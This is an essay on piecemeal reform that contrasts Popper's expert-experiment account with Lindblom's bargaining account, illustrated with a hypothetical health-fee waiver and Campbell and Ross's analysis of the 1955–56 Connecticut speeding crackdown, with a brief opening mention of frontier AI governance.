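# Piecemeal reform as expert experiment and as political bargaining: Popper, Lindblom and the governance of AI

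## Two accounts of reform by small steps

Piecemeal reform means improving a society through limited changes, each of which people can revise once they see how it works. Its best-known defences come from the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1917–2018). Both held that nobody knows enough to redesign a society all at once, but readers usually think they differed on how a reformer's mistakes get corrected. On this reading, Popper's reformer tries out a measure much as a scientist tests a hypothesis, and repairs or drops it if the results are bad. Lindblom's policies come out of bargaining among groups that want different things, and a bad policy changes because the people it hurts push back.

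The choice between these accounts has come up again with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to test these models and study their risks, while firms, states and the public still disagree about what the rules should be.

### Popper against the blueprint

Popper wrote his two main political works while teaching in New Zealand. *The Poverty of Historicism* came out as a series of articles in 1944–45 and as a book in 1957; *The Open Society and Its Enemies* came out in 1945. He called them his "war effort", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. According to a UCL Press chapter titled *The Open Society*, he had long kept his criticisms of Marxism to himself for fear of weakening the opposition to Hitler, and stopped doing so only when Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938. His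 main target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a necessary end. He found it in Plato, Hegel and Marx, and thought it naturally accompanied a second error, the wish to rebuild a whole society from a plan.

Popper argued against utopian politics in a 1940 lecture, "Ideal and Reality in Society", which the blogger leontrolski (2022) reproduced in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. He rejected the plausible idea that, because rational action needs an aim, a rational government must settle on its final aim, the ideal state, before it looks for the means. Popper replied that social life is too complicated for anyone to judge whether a plan on that scale would work. Carrying it out would also take a strong central power, which would have to ignore or silence many complaints and so lose the information it needed to find out that its measures were failing.

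Popper's alternative was piecemeal social engineering, which meant changing one institution at a time to remedy a specific evil and correcting the change based on its results.

### Lindblom against complete analysis

Lindblom began as an economist. He arrived at Yale in the late 1940s and wrote *Politics, Economics, and Welfare* (1953) there with the political scientist Robert Dahl. His most relevant works here are the article "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), the book *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965) and a second article, "Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979). His opponents were economists and management experts rather than revolutionaries. They told democratic governments how a sensible official ought to decide, and almost everyone found their advice obvious.

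Lindblom used the term "synoptic analysis" for the recommended practice of analysing a policy problem completely, with all values, options and consequences. *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959) opens with an official who has to make policy on inflation. To follow this practice, he would list every value at stake, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. He would then set out all possible policies, from abolishing markets to abolishing controls, compare them using economic theory, and choose the one that yields the most value overall. Lindblom compares him with a second official, who simply tries to keep prices level, considers one or two other goals such as employment, and disregards most of the rest.

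Lindblom explained at length why he preferred the second official in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), a paper on the United States federal budget. One reason is the size of the task. The budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the printed hearings to many thousands more, and Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons that a complete review requires. Dividing the work among subcommittees helps, but each subcommittee develops its own aims, and somebody still has to fit the parts together.

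The remaining difficulty is that officials and citizens disagree about values. Elections do not settle the disagreement, because a vote for a candidate is not a vote for each of the candidate's positions, and most budget choices never come up in a campaign. Suppose one legislator wants lower taxes for their own sake and another wants them only as a means to full employment. Both can vote for the same tax cut, but they may never get to the vote if a procedure requires them to agree first on which is the end and which the means.

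The political scientist Bendor, in *Incrementalism*, judged that this critique has stood the test of time well. He rightly treated it separately from Lindblom's positive case for working by small steps, since one can accept that complete analysis is impossible and still doubt Lindblom's alternative. Lindblom was also making a claim about how governments actually behave. According to Gregory's study of his work, he thought synoptic models grossly misrepresented how policy is made.

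Lindblom's replacement had two parts, which are easy to confuse. Disjointed incrementalism is a method of analysis that one official can practise alone. The official compares a few familiar options, concentrates on remedying problems, and proceeds by trial and revision. In partisan mutual adjustment, participants with their own aims coordinate without a central coordinator by bargaining with, persuading and adapting to one another.

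### What they share

Both writers start from human ignorance but explain it differently. In the 1940 lecture, Popper attributed it to lack of experience. Engineers can plan an entire factory, he observed, because they and their predecessors have already made the relevant mistakes on smaller machines, but nobody has made enough of the relevant mistakes with whole societies. This ignorance should shrink as experiments accumulate. Lindblom put more weight on the limits of what a human mind can grasp, calculate and remember, which more experience does not remove. Partly for this reason, he wanted many people, each attending to different consequences, to help make policy.

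Both also put present ills before ideal ends. Popper thought that people can establish the existence of an evil fairly well, since those who suffer can judge for themselves and others can hardly deny that they would not want to change places. People can therefore agree more easily on what to fight than on what to build, so he narrowed the aims of reform to those that nearly everyone could accept. Lindblom went further and argued that people with conflicting aims often need to agree only on the measure itself. In one of his examples, decision-makers settle on a sales tax with quite different purposes in mind.

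Finally, both want steps that people can reverse or adjust. Popper said that if a reform of a single institution goes wrong, the damage is not very great and the readjustment not very difficult. Lindblom's official treats each choice as one in a succession and expects to return to the problem. But the two also measure the size of a step differently. Popper counts the institutions a reform changes. His examples include health schemes, insurance, arbitration courts and education, and he granted that a new kind of tax can have effects throughout society and still be a piecemeal experiment. Lindblom measures the distance from existing policy, and his official considers only options that differ slightly from it. A first national health insurance scheme would be a piecemeal reform by Popper's standard but probably too large a step by Lindblom's.

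Neither standard makes a reformer conservative, although critics of both men have claimed otherwise. Small changes can follow one another quickly and all point in the same direction, as the political scientist Hans Blokland notes in his introduction to Social Science Works' interview *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*. Popper thought that his own generation could achieve much more than the previous century had if it stopped fighting over blueprints.

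### Two readings of piecemeal reform

The technocratic reading holds that piecemeal reform is mainly a task for experts, who design measures and judge them by evidence. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin stated the idea behind this reading, that where people agree on ends, only questions of means remain, and experts can settle those as engineers or doctors do. He did not endorse the hope that all politics could work this way. Cornelissen (2014), in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, opens a chapter on Popper with Berlin's remark. He argues that Popper separates facts from decisions so strictly that his scientific method can justify a choice of means but offers nothing on the choice of ends. A hostile essay, Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack*, goes further and calls Popper's whole understanding of politics technocratic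 because he pictures engineers who build and modify institutions.

Popper often compares politics with engineering, which helps explain why people read him as treating reform as expert experiment, but the comparison is weaker evidence for that reading than it looks. One of his own arguments for fighting urgent evils is that people can reach a reasonable compromise about them and carry out the reform by democratic methods, and engineers do not find compromises by testing.

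The political reading holds that piecemeal reform is mainly a matter of bargaining, persuasion and power among people who want different things. Lindblom is its obvious source. In his 1959 article, as summarised on the University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?* page, the usual test of a good policy is that analysts agree on it, even if they do not agree that it is the best means to any common objective. Budget reformers had listed conflict between the President and Congress among the faults of American government, but Lindblom saw it as a useful way of coordinating decisions.

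Lindblom does not fit his label perfectly either. He told the economists who read his 1961 paper that a political scientist would ask whether these processes prevent too much concentration of power, whereas he was asking whether they help people choose rationally. He defended bargaining partly as a way to solve problems too complicated for any one analyst, which is closer to Popper's concerns than the usual contrast between the two men suggests.

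### Four decisions in a reform

Arguments about whether a reform is "expert" or "political" tend to treat it as a single act with a single author. It is more useful to ask about four decisions, which may lie with four different sets of people:

1. **Who names the problem?** Somebody has to pick out one condition, among many, as the evil that calls for action.
2. **Who designs the remedy?** This covers the choice of the institution to change and the details of the change.
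3. **Who judges the result?** The judge needs facts about what happened and also a standard for calling it a success.
4. **Who can change course?** A finding of failure corrects nothing unless someone with authority acts on it.

Under the technocratic reading, experts dominate the second and third decisions, and their findings largely settle the fourth. Under the political reading, all four are open to dispute, including the choice of what to measure. Neither reading predicts that someone may be well placed to make one of these decisions but not another. Popper's benevolent dictator, for instance, can change course whenever he likes, but he has silenced the people who could have told him that he needed to. An independent auditor can find out that a change is needed but has no power to make it.

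A single small step can fit both descriptions. Suppose a country's public insurer charges patients a fee for every visit to a doctor, and people with diabetes have begun to skip their check-ups. The health ministry proposes to waive the fee for these patients in two provinces for two years.

One can describe this as an experiment. Before the waiver begins, the ministry writes down that it expects more check-ups, fewer emergency admissions and a cost below some limit. After two years its statisticians compare the two provinces with the rest of the country, and the ministry extends the waiver, alters it or lets it lapse.

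One can equally describe the waiver as a bargain. The patients' association wanted to abolish the fee for everybody, the finance ministry wanted no change, and the doctors' association feared more work for the same pay. They settled on diabetes, two provinces and two years because all three could accept those terms. They never agreed on the purpose. The patients' association regards the waiver as a first step towards free care, while the finance ministry hopes to save on hospital bills.

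Both descriptions can be true of the same waiver, and some of its features serve both the experiment and the bargain. Limiting it to two provinces gives the statisticians something to compare, and it also persuaded the finance ministry to sign. Each party has an interest in which outcomes are listed, even though the list looks like a technical matter.

If check-ups rise and emergency admissions stay where they were, the statisticians can establish both facts, but not whether the extra check-ups are worth the money. The patients' association and the finance ministry will disagree about that much as they did before the trial. In this case patients named the problem, officials and lobbyists designed the remedy, and statisticians judged its effects. The government of the day decides whether to change course, so if an election falls before the two years are up, a new health minister may end the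 waiver before the statisticians have reported.

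## What Popper's social engineer does and who chooses the aims

Popper would have called the two-province fee waiver social engineering, and he had fairly definite ideas about how the ministry should carry it out. He never set them out as a numbered method, so a reader has to assemble the procedure from chapters 3 and 9 of *The Open Society*, the middle sections of *The Poverty of Historicism*, and two lectures from 1940 and 1947.

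### From a named evil to a revised institution

In *Utopia and Violence*, a lecture he gave in Brussels in June 1947, Popper advised reformers to choose the evil they consider most urgent, "try patiently to convince people that we can get rid of it", and then attack it directly. He suggested fighting poverty by guaranteeing everyone a minimum income, and epidemics by building hospitals and medical schools. A reformer who works instead towards a good society without poverty can always ask the poor to wait, but Popper held that no generation's misery may be used as a means to a later generation's happiness.

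The engineer then looks for an institution to change. Popper used the word broadly, for businesses, schools, police forces, churches and law courts, and he thought most of them had grown up without anyone designing them. The engineer asks whether an institution serves the aims people have now, while a historicist asks where it came from and what part it has to play in history. According to Knowt's *Popper 1944*, a set of study notes on *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper added that nobody can construct a foolproof institution, and that an institution, like a fortress, needs both a good design and the right people inside.

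To design the change, the engineer has to know what is impossible, or possible only at a price. Popper observed that any law of nature can take this form. The conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "you cannot build a perpetual motion machine". He thought that social science could find laws of the same kind, and his examples include these:

- You cannot introduce agricultural tariffs and also bring down the cost of living.
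- You cannot have full employment without inflation.
- You cannot carry out a political reform without strengthening the forces opposed to it, roughly in proportion to the reform's scope.
- You cannot give someone power over other people without tempting that person to misuse it (Popper credits this one to Lord Acton).

This form makes the laws easy to test, since one clear case of what they forbid refutes them. A government that kept full employment and stable prices together for many years would refute the second law. Popper offered the laws as examples of what an engineer might examine and did not treat them as settled. Even the general claim that intervention makes matters worse can be put in this form (you cannot get this benefit without that harm), so an engineer can investigate it without taking sides in advance.

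The last two laws on the list concern power. An engineer who believes them will expect larger reforms to meet more opposition and will watch the officials who run the new scheme. Popper's engineer therefore considers politics when designing a reform, but only as something to predict and allow for, as a mechanical engineer allows for friction.

Once the measure is in force, the engineer compares what happened with what he expected. For Popper, this comparison makes a reform an experiment in the full sense, whereas a revolution is one only in the loose sense that nobody knows how it will end. The engineer assumes that every political move has drawbacks and looks for them. He changes one institution at a time partly so that he can tell which measure had which effect. Popper also suspected that large plans may never face this comparison, because planners who find that people do not fit the new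 society may try to remould them. No result can then count against the plan, since the planners can take any unhappiness as a sign that the remoulding is unfinished.

The last step is to revise the measure, and Popper knew that reformers resist this. In the 1940 lecture that leontrolski reproduced, he pointed out that people become dogmatically attached to a blueprint they have made great sacrifices for, and that powerful interests come to depend on its success. Small measures create less of this attachment. He hoped they might even lead politicians "to look out for their own mistakes instead of trying to explain them away", which he said would bring scientific method into politics. He did not explain why a politician facing an election would do this.

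Popper is less clear about how large a reform the procedure allows. In *The Poverty of Historicism* he set no upper limit. A new constitution can count as piecemeal, and a series of reforms might change the class structure of a society. He distinguished piecemeal engineering from utopian planning by the reformer's attitude. The utopian has decided beforehand that complete reconstruction is necessary, while the piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about the scope of reform. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, objects that Popper still offers only two options, single problems or the whole of society. Many problems are connected, so that solving one makes others better or worse, and a sensible engineer would study them together. Popper's open mind about scope allows this, but his advice to alter one institution at a time fits it less well.

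### The evidence that Popper was a technocrat

Popper acknowledged that "social technology" and "social engineering" might put off readers who associated them with collectivist planners or technocrats, but he used the terms anyway. The terms alone are weak evidence for the technocratic reading, but the passages in which he explains them support it more strongly.

In chapter 3, as Cornelissen quotes it, Popper's engineer treats institutions as means to ends and judges them "wholly according to their appropriateness, efficiency, simplicity". Judging them "wholly" in this way leaves no room for the loyalty people feel towards a church or a school, or for the respect a court shows to the people who appear before it, unless somebody has already included these among the aims.

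The aims come from outside social engineering. In the same chapter, Popper took a scientific basis for politics to be the factual information that people need to build or alter institutions as they wish. As a citizen, the engineer may demand that others adopt his ends, but as a technologist he has to keep the choice of ends separate from the question of what effects a measure will have. Popper also placed ends outside the scope of technology in *The Poverty of Historicism*.

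Popper classed some questions about freedom as technological. He demanded that the state limit its citizens' freedom equally, and no more than equal limitation requires. He called it a technological difficulty to work out where that limit lies, and described doing so as the main task of legislation in democracies. He also treated the danger that state planning will destroy freedom as a problem for piecemeal social technology. Yet few questions divide political parties more than how far the state may restrict one person for the sake of another. If these questions are technological, experts have a claim to much of what is usually called politics, even though Popper left the legislating to legislators.

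### The evidence that he was not

Popper opened the first volume of *The Open Society* with a line from the Athenian statesman Pericles: "Although only a few may originate a policy ..." Beneath it he put a passage in which Plato says that nobody should ever be without a leader. Shearmur (2023), in *Popper's Open Society and Its Problems*, reads the line from Pericles as leaving the design of policy to a few people and the judgment of it to everyone. He notes that Popper typically treated citizens as critics of policy rather than as people who could expect to formulate it.

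Knowing more does not give the few who design policy a right to govern. In chapter 7 Popper blamed Plato for making "Who should rule?" the central question of politics, because it leads to the answer "the wisest". Popper wanted to ask instead how people can organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers do not do too much damage, so he defined democracy as a system in which the ruled can dismiss their rulers without bloodshed. On this view, an expert in office is one more ruler who may turn out to be incompetent. In the 1947 lecture Popper called Plato's rule of the wise a claim to power based on superior intellectual gifts, and counted it as false rationalism. Wilkie (2009), in *Open Nationalism*, quotes a later book in which Popper calls the control of political institutions the fundamental problem of political theory, a priority that a technocrat would be unlikely to share.

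Popper wanted criticism from everybody partly for the practical reason that laypeople are as likely as experts to encounter a policy's unexpected effects. Dryzek and Ripley (1988), in *The Ambitions of Policy Design*, explain that policies produce such effects, often in surprising places, because they rest on weak social theories. If patients from a neighbouring province begin crossing the border to use the fee waiver, a receptionist may notice months before the statisticians do.

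Popper made a similar argument about science in chapter 23. As Shearmur summarises it, scientists become objective through contact with people who hold different views and presuppositions, provided that each side thinks it may have something to learn. They do not become objective by trying to be, or by believing they have got rid of their prejudices. So when Popper compared politics with science, he had in mind something closer to a public argument among rivals. Readers who find the comparison technocratic tend to picture a laboratory with one investigator in charge. A ministry that tested its own measures in private and accepted no outside criticism would not be acting scientifically by Popper's standard, even if its statistics were excellent.

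Popper had already counted compromise in favour of piecemeal reform in chapter 9 and the 1940 lecture. In *Utopia and Violence* he argued more generally that when opinions differ, people can argue or fight, and when interests clash, they can reach a reasonable compromise or try to destroy the opposing interest. In chapter 24 of *The Open Society* he added that arbitration may produce a settlement acceptable to most people because it is equitable.

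Even so, the attitude Popper recommended differs from bargaining. It extends two rules of legal procedure to opinions in general: hear both sides, and do not let a party to the case act as judge. He would rather fail to convince an opponent than succeed by threats or persuasive propaganda. In Lindblom's process, every participant is a party to the case and argues to win the support they need. Popper's negotiators must also be willing to change their own minds. He admitted that such a discussion requires this attitude on both sides, and that it is impossible with someone who would rather shoot you than be convinced by you.

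The technocratic reading is therefore right about who designs measures but wrong about who judges them and who holds power. Shearmur finds problems on both sides of this division. Popper invites every citizen to criticise, but it is unclear which institutions would carry the criticism to decision-makers. Existing democracies are better at letting people express feelings about a policy than at helping them develop an objection that officials can answer.

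Shearmur also thinks that Popper gave experts too little weight. Specialists may discover that something people want is incompatible with something else they will not give up, and disliking that finding does not refute it. Shearmur therefore recommends a degree of critical deference to expert judgement, though he grants that Popper would not have welcomed this. Yet Popper's own "you cannot" laws describe constraints of this kind, and the engineer could do little if the public ignored every such law it disliked.

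### Facts, decisions and the charge of decisionism

The division between engineer and citizen rests on Popper's argument, in chapter 5 of *The Open Society*, that no statement about what people ought to do follows from a statement of fact. One of his examples is equality before the law, which he saw as a demand that people decide to make. It does not depend on the theory that all men are born equal, which he thought was probably false. In 1947 he made the same point about natural science, arguing that a scientist cannot work out from physics alone whether to build a plough, an aeroplane or an atomic bomb.

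Critics usually treat this separation as part of what makes Popper technocratic, but it also limits experts. Popper's deeper reason for it was that people are responsible for their own decisions and cannot pass that responsibility to God, nature, society or history. By the same reasoning, they cannot pass it to a research report, and an official who says that the evidence requires a policy has made a decision without admitting it.

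Popper denied that decisions about ends must be arbitrary, and he suggested several ways to reason about them. People can work out the consequences of each option before they choose. They can also consider whether a demand would be acceptable to several major moral and political creeds, especially creeds that otherwise disagree. Popper proposed this test in an unpublished paper of the mid-1940s. Where people can't agree, they can look for a compromise.

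This advice gives the parties to the fee waiver little help once they disagree about whether the extra check-ups were worth the money. Popper would want the patients' association and the finance ministry to listen to each other and find fair terms. He does not explain who else should take part, how to weigh the interests of patients against those of taxpayers, or what should happen if the two years run out before anyone agrees. Cornelissen remarks that Popper says little about the kind of citizenship he envisages. This omission is serious because Popper's theory leaves citizens to choose all the aims.

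Cornelissen's main charge is more basic and concerns the choice of the piecemeal method itself. Popper thinks it rational to fight evils rather than pursue ideals. Science, as he defines it, tests factual claims, and a preference for reducing suffering is not a factual claim, so he needs a wider conception of reason than the scientific one. He offers "reasonableness", an attitude of listening to arguments and learning from experience. But he concedes that no argument can bring a person to adopt this attitude, because arguments only impress people who have already adopted it. In the Brussels lecture he said that he chose rationalism because he hated violence, and that his faith in reason was itself irrational.

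Cornelissen concludes that Popper's political proposals remain personal appeals, though Popper says otherwise, and that Popper comes close to decisionism, the view that political decisions are not open to rational consideration. The charge goes back to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It is uncomfortable because the best-known decisionist is Carl Schmitt, with whom Popper would not have wanted to be associated. Cornelissen softens the charge by noting that Popper allows for arbitration and compromise, but he is not satisfied by the test of the major creeds. If a creed counts only because many people accept it, Popper has made moral standards depend on historical circumstance, which he had set out to avoid.

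Other critics have argued that values come first in Popper's system. In *Historical Laws*, a discussion of *The Poverty of Historicism*, Marcuse (1959) judged Popper's arguments against historicism to be ultimately political. The political theorist Geoffrey Stokes, whom Cornelissen cites, holds that Popper's commitment to freedom and toleration precedes his theory of knowledge. Popper partly agreed, since he wrote of an ethical basis of science. If these critics are right, Popper favoured piecemeal engineering because he already cared about suffering and freedom, and it is not a neutral technique that happens to suit a liberal democracy.

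The charge of decisionism is a weaker objection to Popper's practical politics than it appears. Argument can still be useful among people who are willing to listen, even though it cannot make anyone willing, and the parties to a dispute about doctors' fees mostly are. Popper's own case against utopias is an argument about ends. It gives anyone who hates violence a reason to avoid aims that only violence could settle, though he conceded that it would not persuade someone who admires violence.

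Popper had no account of arguments that fall short of scientific proof but rest on more than preference, as most political arguments do. The philosopher Elisabeth Ströker thought he could have supplied one by openly distinguishing scientific rationality from the broader reasonableness he relied on. Even then, he would have needed to explain how reasonable people who still disagree should reach a decision.

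### Whether people agree on evils

Popper had little need to discuss disputes over ends because he expected reformers to choose ends that few people dispute. In 1947 he called it a fact, "and not a very strange fact", that people can agree through discussion, without great difficulty, on which evils are the most intolerable. People live with these evils every day, and those who don't can hear about them from others. Ideals, by contrast, he thought came from dreams, poets and prophets, and people could only proclaim them.

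Dryzek and Ripley reply that agreement on the worst ills is rare, and their main counterexample is the American civil rights movement. When civil rights came to prominence in the 1960s, people did not immediately agree even on the nature of the problem, though massive racial discrimination seems like the kind of evil everyone should recognize. They cite Martin Luther King's "Letter from Birmingham Jail", which criticizes white moderates who kept urging Black Americans to be patient. They suggest that willingness to accept slow reform may depend more on one's place in society than on principled caution.

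Agreement can also break down later. Depression and war created a consensus behind the New Deal, Roosevelt's programme of economic relief and reform, and post-war growth allowed welfare programmes to expand at no obvious cost to the groups that supported them. The economic troubles of the 1970s then exposed divisions among those groups. Dryzek and Ripley conclude that most policy debates are disputes over how to define the problem, and that a politics of fighting evils has little advantage here over one of pursuing goods.

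The civil rights case exposes a gap in Popper's reasoning. Few white Americans in the segregated South would have changed places with their Black neighbours, so segregation was clearly an evil by the test he proposed in 1940, but people still disagreed about it. Some benefited from it, while others thought it was just, or thought it was wrong but not the federal government's business. Knowing that a group suffers does not settle whether its suffering is unjust, who should act, or who should bear the burden.

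Still, Dryzek and Ripley go too far when they find almost no difference between evils and ideals. Popper's claim was that people agree more easily on evils than on ideals. Republicans and Democrats who would never have agreed on an ideal society combined against a definite evil when they voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Southern senators put up determined resistance, and the coalition outvoted its opponents without convincing all of them.

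Shearmur attributes a more modest position to Popper. On his account, Popper asks people with a humanitarian outlook but different ideals to find out what they can agree is unacceptable, and it is not enough that some of them think a thing bad. Reformers therefore have to reach agreement through discussion and cannot assume it at the start. This version is easier to defend against the civil rights example, but if reform must wait until others accept that a group's suffering is unacceptable, groups whom nobody listens to will wait longest. Dryzek and Ripley rightly deny that the lack of a consensus in the 1960s was a reason to do nothing.

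### How Popper would assign the four decisions

Popper would let the people who suffer name the problem, along with anyone who takes up their case and persuades others that it is urgent. Experts can help establish how widespread a condition is, but calling it the greatest evil is a decision rather than a finding, and they have no special authority to make that decision.

The "few" in the quotation from Pericles design the remedy. They need technical knowledge, including knowledge of which results cannot be achieved without others, and they work towards aims that citizens have set. The technocratic reading fits Popper best here, although he wants the designers to publish their proposals and expect attacks on them.

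Popper would let everyone judge the results. Specialists can measure a reform's effects, but other specialists must be free to challenge the measurements, and the people who live with the reform can report effects that nobody thought to measure. Citizens should again decide whether the results are good enough.

The power to change course lies with a government that voters can dismiss. This is the weakest of Popper's answers. Dismissal protects people against tyranny and gross incompetence, but it is poorly suited to correcting a single measure, because voters judge a government as a whole and will not remove it over a fee waiver in two provinces. If the results embarrass the health minister, Popper's procedure requires the minister to admit the mistake and adjust the scheme, but it relies on the minister's critical attitude and other people's complaints.

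## How a reform is tested and what a small trial cannot show

Suppose the health minister sincerely wants to know whether the fee waiver worked, and check-ups in the two provinces have risen by a fifth. The waiver may have caused the rise, but so may a television campaign about diabetes or a new clinic in one of the provinces. Popper told his engineer to compare results with expectations and to change one institution at a time. But he gave little advice on how to recognise the effect of that change while other things are changing too.

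In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald Campbell asked governments to try out programmes against specific social problems, find out whether they work, and keep, alter or drop them accordingly. He thought that most programmes ended without an evaluation anyone could interpret, although many people believed that governments already worked this way. Dryzek and Ripley class him as a Popperian, but he cited Popper for the idea that science owes its objectivity to competitive criticism, not for piecemeal social engineering.

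### Ruling out rival explanations

Campbell listed nine ways in which a change can look like the effect of a reform when it isn't. An outside event may have caused it, or the figures may have been moving in that direction for years. The figures may vary so much that one good year is not evidence of an effect. Officials may have changed how they keep records when they changed the policy. The people who received the benefit may have differed from everyone else before it began. An evaluator asks which of these explanations is plausible in the case at hand and looks for data that would settle it. Campbell refused to let critics reject a result merely because another explanation was conceivable.

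Random assignment deals with most of the list at once. If the ministry draws lots to decide which districts get the waiver, the winning districts will on average resemble the losing ones in everything except the waiver, including things nobody has thought to measure. With only two winners, though, chance could easily produce a misleading difference. Campbell therefore preferred many small units, as long as officials would actually run the policy through them.

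Few politicians want to explain a lottery to the people who lose it, so Campbell looked for situations in which they could justify one. In the trials of the Salk polio vaccine, some children received an injection of salt water instead. He argued that this would have been morally impossible if there had been enough vaccine for every child. Since there was not, most children would have gone without anyway, and he thought a lottery was the most democratic way to share something scarce. A national reform usually reaches some districts later than others, so officials can randomise the order and use the districts still waiting as a comparison. For pilot projects, he suggested letting the usual lobbying decide which areas were eligible and then holding a public lottery between matched pairs of them. The finance ministry and the patients' association could bargain over a list of provinces in this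 way, and the statisticians would still get a fair comparison.

When officials insist on giving a benefit to the neediest, Campbell's regression discontinuity design can test its effect if they apply a strict cut-off. If a job-training programme admits every applicant whose family income is below a fixed line, applicants just below the line are nearly the same as those just above it. A sudden jump in later earnings at the line is good evidence that the training raised earnings, at least for people near the line. The design fails if officials bend the rule, because their exceptions usually reflect real differences in applicants' prospects.

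When a government applies a reform to everyone at once, the evaluator has to compare the outcome with earlier years. In an interrupted time series, the evaluator plots the outcome over many periods and looks for a break at the time of the reform. Campbell ranked this the weakest of the designs he recommended, but it is much stronger when a similar place without the reform supplies a second series. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, give the example of new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona. The trend in road deaths changed in both places, but there was no comparable change in El Paso, which had kept its laws the same.

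### The Connecticut speeding crackdown

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that every driver convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence, sixty on a second, and indefinitely on a third. Ribicoff appointed the local judges and threatened not to reappoint those who seemed lax. In the first half of 1956 the state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding, up from 231 in the same period of 1955. Deaths for the year fell to 284. Ribicoff announced that the programme had saved forty lives, a 12.3 per cent reduction in deaths, and called it "definitely worthwhile".

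Campbell and the sociologist H. Laurence Ross (1968), in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, used these figures to show how comparing two years can mislead. One rival explanation is chance, whose effect can be roughly calculated. If the danger on the roads had not changed and each death were independent of the others, annual totals near 300 would vary with a standard deviation of about 17 (the square root of 300), and the difference between two years would have a standard deviation of about 25. Two years would then differ by 40 or more deaths in roughly one pair in ten. Real totals vary more than this, since one crash can kill several people and one icy month can cause many crashes.

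Ribicoff's timing made the crackdown's effect even harder to judge. He acted because 1955 was so bad, and an unusually bad year is normally due in part to bad luck that will not recur. Statisticians call the resulting improvement regression to the mean. Suppose that 280 people die in a typical year. If none of a bad year's excess carries over, the best forecast after a year with 324 deaths is 280, a fall of 44 without any crackdown. If half the excess carries over, the best forecast is 302, and regression accounts for 22 of the 40 lives. In general, if successive years have the same spread and a correlation of *r*, the expected excess next year is *r* times this year's. The Connecticut series was too short to estimate *r* with any confidence, so nobody could work out how much of the fall was due to regression. Campbell thought regression was probably the most common form of self-deception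 in the literature on experimental reform.

The longer series, from 1951 to 1959, gave Ribicoff's claim mixed support. Deaths rose more than twice as much from 1954 to 1955 as they fell the following year, which fits the suspicion that an unusually bad year prompted the crackdown. The fall in 1956 was the largest of the period, but those in 1952, 1954 and 1958 were nearly as large. But deaths had risen in some years before the crackdown, and they did not rise in any of the years after it.

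For comparison, Campbell and Ross pooled the neighbouring states of New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Connecticut's death rate per head overtook theirs in 1955. After the crackdown it fell faster than theirs, and the gap kept widening until 1959. Regression can explain a drop in 1956 but hardly a gap still growing three years later. But Rhode Island had a similar spike in 1955 and an even larger fall in 1956 without any crackdown. Its rate then climbed again while Connecticut's went on falling. Someone who looked only at 1956 would have had good reason to think the crackdown did nothing.

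The educational researcher Gene Glass (1968), in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment*, analysed the same period month by month, after removing the yearly cycle in which deaths peak in winter. Connecticut's figures alone were inconclusive. Relative to the average of the other four states, its rate fell by 0.408 deaths per 100 million miles driven, and chance alone would produce a shift that large about 6.5 per cent of the time. Connecticut's own rate fell by only 0.152. The remaining 0.256 is a rise in the other states, so the result depends on assuming that Connecticut would have shared that rise without the crackdown. Glass had not corrected for regression either, and wrote that he was not clear how to do so.

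In their joint paper, Campbell and Ross reported a sustained decline but "no unequivocal proof" that the crackdown had caused it. A year later Campbell, impressed by the figures for 1957 to 1959, was willing to conclude that the crackdown had some effect. Neither conclusion supports a claim that it saved forty lives in the first year.

The records also showed effects that Ribicoff had not publicised. Before 1956 the police had caught almost nobody driving on a suspended licence, but such drivers soon made up 4 to 6 per cent of all suspensions. Campbell and Ross thought that many residents needed a car so badly that they drove anyway, though tighter enforcement may explain part of the increase. The courts also seem to have acquitted a larger share of accused speeders, perhaps because judges found the new penalty too harsh. Popper wanted critics to look for side effects like these, which an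 evaluator who counted only deaths would have missed.

### Officials who can afford to find out

Connecticut's officials had committed themselves to a remedy, and they changed their argument when deaths surged in the late summer of 1956. By the start of September the year's total had reached 194, against 195 a year earlier. The officials then pointed out that the national toll was rising and that Connecticut's drivers were covering more miles. They also noted that a smaller proportion of accidents was fatal, which was true because the total accident rate had gone up.

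Campbell used the term "trapped administrators" for officials who have promised that a reform will work and cannot risk learning that it hasn't. His ironic advice for guaranteeing success was to start in the worst year and the worst place, because things are then almost certain to improve. Administrators should also collect testimonials from grateful recipients, preferably signed and handed to the people who run the programme. In a job-training scheme, they should compare those who finished the course with those who dropped out, leaving out anyone who quit because they had found a job.

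Campbell's experimental administrator promises to keep working on a problem, for example by announcing that the government will try policy A for five years and switch to policy B if there has been no significant improvement. The failure of A does not then threaten the administrator's job, which was to persist until something worked. Campbell also wanted researchers to evaluate policies rather than individual administrators, since officials who feel threatened will sabotage the measurements.

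Popper hoped that politicians would begin to look for their own mistakes, but he did not explain what would induce them to. Campbell at least described a promise that would make it safe for them to look. He did not show that voters would reward such a promise, and a rival who is certain that policy B will work may well sound more attractive than a minister who proposes to try policy A and see whether it works. Campbell feared that the predicament might permanently rule out experimental reform.

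### When a small success does not scale

Even a flawless trial measures only how a reform affects its participants while the trial lasts. The political theorist Jon Elster (1987), in *The Possibility of Rational Politics*, doubted that a government can learn much from this about the reform it really has in mind. He compared piecemeal reform to climbing by taking any step that leads uphill and stopping when none does. He granted that this is a good way to avoid disasters, but the reformer may end up on a low hill far from the highest one.

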